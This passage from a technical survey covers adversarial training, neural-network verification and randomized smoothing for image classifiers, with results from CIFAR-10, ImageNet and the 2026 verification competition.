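| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network did no better against PGD than the network trained without adversarial examples. Single-step training had reduced the loss that the single-step attack could cause, but not the worst-case loss. A researcher who tested only with the single-step attack would still have ranked the second network far above the third.

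The size of the network also affected accuracy. A narrower version trained on PGD examples had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under PGD. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training gave every image the same label when the team trained them against PGD. A robust classifier has to label every allowed variation of each image correctly, which can require a much more complicated decision boundary than separating the original images.

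### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD makes training slow because every update to the weights requires several extra gradient computations. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe took almost 83 hours on a single graphics card, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). Wong and colleagues went back to single-step training, but started the step from a random image within the budget instead of from the original. They then tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

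| Training attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With faster training techniques from a speed competition, the single-step runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69 minutes. A shorter schedule reached 45% accuracy against PGD attacks in six minutes.

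The two failed networks had clean accuracy as high as the others, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been fairly robust loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of passes through the data, even on the training images, while still resisting the single-step attack. They found that they could detect the collapse with little computation by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each pass, and stopping training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping in time gave the first network in the table 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

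Wong and colleagues suspected that the single-step examples were too uniform. A step from the original image changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network can learn to resist only those changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful changes did tend to lie further inside the budget.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind the single step is more accurate over short distances. If so, a random start should stop helping at larger budgets, and the experiments support this. At a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found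 that in longer training a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th. Better starting points can close most of the gap with PGD training. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports 52.81% accuracy under ten-step PGD for a single-step method that learns where to start, compared with 53.33% for PGD training, which took three times as long.

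The collapse can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes single-step training of a large transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 52.22% under ten-step PGD, slightly better than a smaller version's, so a quick PGD check would not have revealed the problem. Its robust accuracy under the standard test was only 43.78%, and training with two steps raised that to 47.60%.

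Single-step training can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and used an exact proof method to check their robustness at 0.1. The single-step network was provably robust on 96.8% of test digits and had 97.53% accuracy under PGD, compared with 96.7% and 97.66% for the PGD-trained network. The guarantee came from the separate proof method, which was too slow to use at a budget of 0.3 or on networks trained on anything larger than MNIST.

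### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually improve, or at least don't get worse, when training continues after they fit the training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can become less robust as training continues. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the error under ten-step PGD throughout. The error on test images was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the planned reduction in the size of the weight updates at pass 100. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

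The effect appeared on every dataset tested. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error rose from 71.9% to 78.6%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, although the final figure varied a lot between passes.

Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The network resists PGD on the training images, but this resistance doesn't extend to new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against PGD even on the training images. Reducing the size of the weight updates more smoothly did not prevent the rise and gave a worse best result. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images did no better than stopping training early. Only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping, but the results then varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

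In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the adversarial validation error to decide when to stop training, because the clean error had stopped changing. Later researchers often ignored the stopping point when comparing methods, which made some new methods look better than they were.

### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

The best-known example is TRADES, a training loss that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts: the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack, and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

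L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image x, and x′ is an image within the budget. The first term rewards the correct label on clean images. The second penalises any difference between f(x) and f(x′), which pushes the boundary away from the clean image. The search for x′ has to start slightly off x, because the gradient of the second term is zero at x.

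Zhang and colleagues derived this loss from a proved upper bound on robust error. The bound contains the true maximum, but the algorithm replaces that maximum with whatever PGD finds, so the trained network has no guarantee.

The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it to 5 increased accuracy under attack by another 6 points but reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, where the task is easier, the same sweep reduced clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

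With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of this improvement appears to come from when training is stopped. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES, the error was 44.1% at its lowest and 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had an error of 43.2%. They chose the stopping points using the test images, which slightly understates the error for both methods, but the comparison is still fair.

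TRADES also remained useful because the second term of its loss does not use the label, so a network can learn from unlabelled images too.

### Larger networks and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits them. Researchers have therefore used image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps by training eight sizes of the same architecture, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. Their more than 230 training runs used seven versions of the image data, which differed in quality.

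They summarised the results with a formula for the test loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become. The fitted values of B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. When the resemblance is close, the best use of a growing compute budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

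The formula suggested that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point above the old record. Because the team used the formula to choose the settings in advance, this result supports it better than its fit to past runs does.

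Their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. Training it took 300 million different generated images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Most training batches contained one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%.

In adversarial training on this scale, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A forward pass is one calculation of the network's scores, and an ordinary update takes the equivalent of three. An adversarial update takes 27, of which the ten PGD steps take 20, computing the clean outputs takes one, and the TRADES loss and its gradient take six.

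Extrapolated to unlimited computation and perfect generated images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. The team estimates that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024. That is about a billion times the computation used for their best network. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, and the formula covers only one architecture and one training method. The result supports the conclusion that adding computation alone is an impractical way to solve the problem, but a more efficient method would follow a different curve.

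### Whether people can classify the remaining images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the method is deficient or that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore ran their labelling test on the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. The three participants labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. They then labelled the original versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Many of the images were therefore hard to begin with, but the attack made them considerably harder.

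If the three people had labelled all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level the formula predicts. The agreement is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. The 90.46% figure does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack searched for images that fool this particular network, and a search aimed at people might have fooled them more often. The three also saw the attacked version of each image before the original, which may have helped them label the original.

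The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, one of which was GPT-4, recognised it, or if one person recognised it with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain some of the network's errors, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

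Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to label an image a dog when it now looks like a cat, which may partly explain the loss of clean accuracy.

A robust network also need not group objects as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a study of four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD and 17 more from RobustBench.

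### ImageNet and vision-language models

On ImageNet, researchers usually test at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. In 2020, Wong and colleagues' single-step method took 12 hours to produce a network with 55.45% clean accuracy and 30.18% under PGD. By 2022, the transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reached 47.60% accuracy under stronger attacks. With ordinary training, the same transformers had clean accuracies of 80% to 83%, about 10 points higher than with adversarial training.

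The choice of architecture accounts for some of the progress. *EasyRobust* (2025) compares networks under AutoAttack at 4/255. A small transformer was 4.30 points more robust than ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, and 1.33 points more accurate on clean images. VGG13, an early design, had an accuracy of only 23.08% under attack and 49.14% on clean images. Recent changes to the training method have brought smaller gains. For instance, *S2O* (2026) uses statistics of the network's weights during training and reports gains of 2.2 and 3.4 points for two transformers on Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet.

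Researchers are also applying adversarial training to models that combine images and text, as in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026). Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already had ordinary training, so only the last stage needs extra computation to generate the attacks.

### Budgets and norms not used in training

A network trained at one budget is at least as robust at any smaller one, because the smaller budget allows no new changes. It may be less robust at larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just above that value. Its first layer had learned to apply thresholds to the pixel values, probably ones that suited changes of up to 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, lost accuracy more gradually above its training budget.

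Mądry and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network with changes limited in the L2 norm, which had not been used in its training. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at an L2 budget of 4.5, but no classifier could be that robust, because changes of that size can turn a digit into something a person would label differently. An attack that uses only the predicted labels, not gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile. They think that the learned thresholds had masked the gradients. The network still resisted L2 attacks better than one with ordinary training, but PGD, the attack used in its training, greatly overstated the difference.

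## Proofs for a trained network by bounds and exact search

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however strong the attack. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that takes a trained network, an image and a budget and tries to prove that no allowed change alters the predicted label. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown" even when the network is robust.

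A verifier doesn't change the network, so it can't make the network more robust. Brau and colleagues also point out that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool and also hard to certify, while a linear classifier is easy to certify even if its margins are tiny.

### Networks as lists of constraints

To search exactly, a verifier writes the network and the allowed changes as constraints. Each weighted sum becomes an equation, and an L-infinity budget becomes two inequalities per colour value. The verifier adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is none, the network is robust to the allowed changes at that image.

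Without ReLUs this would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A ReLU with input z and output y has two possible states: active, with z ≥ 0 and y = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the problem linear again, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Mixed-integer programming represents each choice by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

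y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of a. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this approach can handle medium-sized networks, but that it takes much longer on ordinary networks than on those trained to make proofs easy.

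### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and so avoids making most of these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from trial values and corrects one violated constraint after another. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs the mismatches one by one, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only if the same ReLU has needed five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable. In many runs, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

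The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. Each solver had up to four hours for each of eight simple problems. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved three, and four general logic solvers solved at most two each.

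Some of the proofs covered whole regions of flight situations. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never give an all-clear in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. In another case, the search found an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

They also tested the robustness of one network at five points. At one point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 produced an adversarial example took 6 seconds, and proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. At another, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the smallest change that produces one is between those two sizes.

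### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. They showed that it is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about networks.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. If a clause has the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU can compute

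1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the clause outputs add up to the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

The proof also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The extra ReLUs that Katz and colleagues use for this don't work as printed, because an input of 0.5 passes their test. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero fixes this, since the expression is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) also cite a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

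NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case. Any one method is unlikely to be fast on all networks, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

### A bound calculated by hand

Incomplete verifiers skip the search and compute a lower bound on the margin directly. Take a network with two inputs whose margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3

and an "image" at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.

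Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation (IBP), passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so both ReLUs output between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1. Because the bound is negative, it doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

But the two extremes can't occur together, because the first sum is lowest when x₁ = 0.9 and the second expression is highest when x₁ = 1.1. A method that keeps each quantity as a linear function of the inputs preserves this shared dependence on x₁. Both ReLUs are active for every allowed perturbation, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 = 2x₂ + 0.3. Its minimum is 0.1, at x₂ = −0.1, so the network is provably robust at this image.

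### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The calculation was exact because neither ReLU could switch. If we move the image to x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0, keep the same budget, and lower the constant from 0.3 to 0.21, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ now range from −0.1 to 0.3. The true minimum margin is 0.01, so the network is still narrowly robust.

Linear methods such as CROWN enclose a ReLU that can switch between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, which here gives ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1). The lower line is αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. Since the margin adds the first ReLU and subtracts the second, it is at least

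α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) + 0.21

The minimum of this expression is at a corner of the budget. It is −0.09 for α = 0 (the same as the interval bound), −0.04 for α = 1, and −0.015 for the best choice, α = 0.75. In a deep network, the method replaces the ReLUs with lines one layer at a time, from the output back to the image.

No choice of α gives a proof here, but splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂ does. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 0.21. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and with α = 1 the bound becomes 2x₂ + 0.21, which is at least 0.01. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves robustness.

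Branch-and-bound repeats this on a large scale. It drops every case whose bound is positive and splits the rest again until no cases remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent and uses multipliers β to include the split conditions in the bound. In the case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, for example, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) with a positive β cannot raise the margin, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. The program processes many cases at once on a graphics card, and for smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

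### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verification programs on standard hardware in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions from 24 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN answered 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 answers. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark, with a limit of under two minutes per question.

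An entry called SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of that difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card.

The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The image networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Their perturbation budget was also only 1/255.

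The 94% success rate does not apply to networks in general, because the proposers chose the questions and a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. Eight of the programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, so the reliability of a proof depends on the software that produced it.

### The convex relaxation barrier

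For a ReLU that can switch, the smallest convex region containing its graph between l and u is a triangle. The two lower edges follow the graph, and the upper edge is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Verification becomes a linear program if each such ReLU's input and output can be any point in its triangle. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer constraints gives the same triangle.

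Salman and colleagues showed that many fast verifiers are weaker versions of this relaxation. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem has the same optimum as its dual, a companion problem in which every trial solution gives a valid lower bound. The corresponding dual of the original, unrelaxed problem is no better, although some researchers had hoped that using a dual would give tighter bounds. All methods of this kind therefore face the same limit, which Salman and colleagues called a barrier.

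To see how much existing bounds could improve before reaching the barrier, the researchers spent 22 CPU-years computing the best possible relaxed bounds for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These bounds were only slightly better than those of a much faster existing method. The smallest adversarial changes that PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest changes the bounds could prove harmless. The gap was not much smaller when the bounds were compared with exact answers, in the cases where an exact solver was feasible, so a weak attack probably doesn't fully explain it.

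The second calculation by hand is a small example of the barrier. Its bound of −0.015 is the optimum of the triangle relaxation, so no method within the framework can prove that network robust at that image. The relaxed minimum is at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −0.1, where the triangle allows the second ReLU to output 0.225 although its real output is 0.2.

Splitting, which proved the example with two cases, is one of several ways past the barrier. Other methods relax several neurons together or describe each neuron more precisely. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats a neuron as a function of all its inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the example, the point (0.1, −0.1) is halfway between (0, −0.1), where the second ReLU outputs 0.1, and (0.2, −0.1), where it outputs 0.3. The smallest convex region over both inputs therefore allows an output of at most 0.2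 at the midpoint, and the bound rises to the true 0.01 without splitting. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea beat the strongest method that the barrier permits.

### Limits of interval arithmetic

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a limit that applies even to networks designed for interval arithmetic. If several inputs give the same output, then some box strictly smaller than the one enclosing those inputs has interval bounds that still include that output, even if no input in the smaller box produces it.

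The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a simple case. The inputs −1 and 1 both give 1. On the smaller interval from −0.6 to 0.6, each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.6, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.2 and cannot rule out an output of 1, although the real maximum is 0.6. A useful classifier has to give many different images similar scores, so some imprecision of this kind is unavoidable.

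Splitting the interval helps here too, because the interval bounds are exact on each half, from −0.6 to 0 and from 0 to 0.6. Splitting the input ranges works well for a network with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu. For an image with 3,072 values, halving each range once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Training for provable bounds

If the bounds for an existing network are too loose, its designers can train a new one with tighter bounds. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. To get the upper bound, certified training computes guaranteed lower bounds on the correct class's margin over each wrong class and substitutes them into the cross-entropy formula. If the result for a training image is below log 2, the network is provably robust on that image.

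Wong and Kolter introduced an early method for training networks with provable bounds in 2018, using the dual of the triangle relaxation. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound, so they didn't have to solve a linear program for every image at every training update.

IBP training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses plain intervals. If the inputs to a layer with weights W have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs before the ReLUs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where b is the layer's constant term and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. But the bounds of an untrained network are so wide that training has to start with a tiny budget and enlarge it over hundreds of passes through the data. CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the inner layers and a linear bound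 for the final output, and can shift to pure intervals as the budget grows. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% came from this method.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Training with intervals usually beats training with tighter linear relaxations, even though one would expect a tighter bound to give a better training loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier research.

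According to Jovanović and colleagues, tighter bounds are harder to optimise because they can change discontinuously. Some linear methods set the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can then switch the slope and abruptly change the loss, so the gradient is a poor guide to reducing the loss.

Mao and colleagues found that IBP training also changes the network so that intervals bound it more tightly. In the first hand calculation, for example, the interval bound was loose because x₁ entered both ReLUs and then cancelled out. Suppose training reduces the weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.25 in both. The true minimum stays at 0.1, but both ReLUs now range from 0.125 to 0.375, and the interval bound rises from −0.1 to 0.05, which is high enough for a proof. Training on the linear bound would give no reason for this change, since that bound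 was already exact.

The disadvantage is that intervals also penalise weights the network needs for telling classes apart, so accuracy on clean images suffers. Newer methods therefore combine intervals with attacks:

- SABR runs PGD and then computes intervals only for a small box around the image that PGD found.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss under PGD.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also uses a weighted average, but its attack term trains the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher".

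None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so researchers run a complete verifier after training to get the guarantee. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on intervals in their TinyImageNet experiments, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the network no longer suited the verifier.

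### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. All rows are from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, except one for a pair of MTL-IBP networks used as benchmarks in the 2026 competition. CC-DIST is another method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
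|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, combining intervals with attacks has raised certified accuracy by about ten points and clean accuracy by up to 16. At 8/255, the best ReLU network's certified accuracy is only about half a point higher than plain IBP's. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods equally thoroughly and also found small differences at the larger budget, where even IBP and CROWN-IBP gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. SortNet does better at 8/255 because it limits how much any change to the input can alter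 the network's output. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the paper on CC-DIST, omits 8/255 from its review of progress because networks of this type lead so clearly there.

A certified figure also depends on the verifier and its time limit. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 6.58% of the test images undecided for the competition's network at 2/255, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images were undecided, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% and it may be the more robust network.

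Many published figures also slightly overestimate performance on new images. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, and they did so themselves to make their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate images, the results were always worse. The individual proofs are still valid, because they don't depend on how researchers chose the settings.

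### Why defence papers rarely include proofs

A successful verifier run proves a property of one network on one set of inputs, so even a retrained copy needs a new run.

Few defence papers contain such theorems, mainly because networks trained only against attacks are very hard to verify. Melis and colleagues trained teachers and students with the same seven-layer architecture. The CIFAR-10 teacher for perturbations of up to 8/255 classified 73.55% of clean images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and the teacher was probably not robust on some of them. But the verifier also proved none for the other four teachers, so the share of provable images is likely to be low.

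The student for 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, less than a percentage point below its 36.69% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 53.69%, almost 20 points lower than the teacher's, and the teacher was also more accurate under attack. A team that wants proofs therefore has to plan for them before training and accept lower accuracy on both measures.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which networks were chosen as best. They suggest designing certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to gain a few more proofs. A system in use would need a new proof for every input, and Brau and colleagues consider complete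 verification too slow for real-time use on networks of any interesting size.

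## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

Complete verification needs a network's weights and becomes impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems. The defender adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on them, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this majority vote rather than to the network itself, which can have any size or design.

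The noise is Gaussian, which means that every colour value gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If f is the ordinary network, or base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, while the certified radii are mostly below 2. A small change to the image therefore hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't shift much.

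### Origins in differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a standard for protecting personal data. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If an allowed change turns x into x′, the average score of each class then satisfies

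score at x ≤ eᵃ · score at x′ + b

where a and b are small when the privacy is strong. The same holds with x and x′ exchanged.

Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.01, and the two leading classes have average scores of 0.9 and 0.1. After any allowed change, the first class still scores at least (0.9 − 0.01)/e^0.5, or about 0.54. The second scores at most 0.1 · e^0.5 + 0.01, or about 0.17, so the label stays the same.

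This defence was the first certified one to work on a large ImageNet network, but the radii it guaranteed were much smaller than the vote justified. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

### Deriving the certified radius

Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the same for every change of L2 length less than

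R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since that probability is 90% for z = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible base classifier f. When an attacker changes the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The defender knows only that f gives the leading label to 90% of the original cloud. That label's share of the shifted cloud is lowest if f assigns it only to the points that the shift makes rarer.

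For Gaussian noise, the density of the shifted cloud at a point z, divided by the density of the original cloud there, is

exp(δ·z/σ² + constant)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and gives the leading label to everything on the side the cloud is moving away from. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, proves that no other region containing 90% of the original cloud would lose more of the cloud when it moves.

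The problem now has only one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) = 0.64 from the original image, and a shift of length ‖δ‖ reduces the leading label's share to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A shift of 0.3 can reduce the top class's share from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds meet when ‖δ‖ = R.

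A shorter proof uses the fact that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, the leading class's transformed share falls by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, and the runner-up's rises by at most 2. The gap of 2.56 between them therefore shrinks by at most 4 per unit, so closing it requires an L2 change of at least 0.64.

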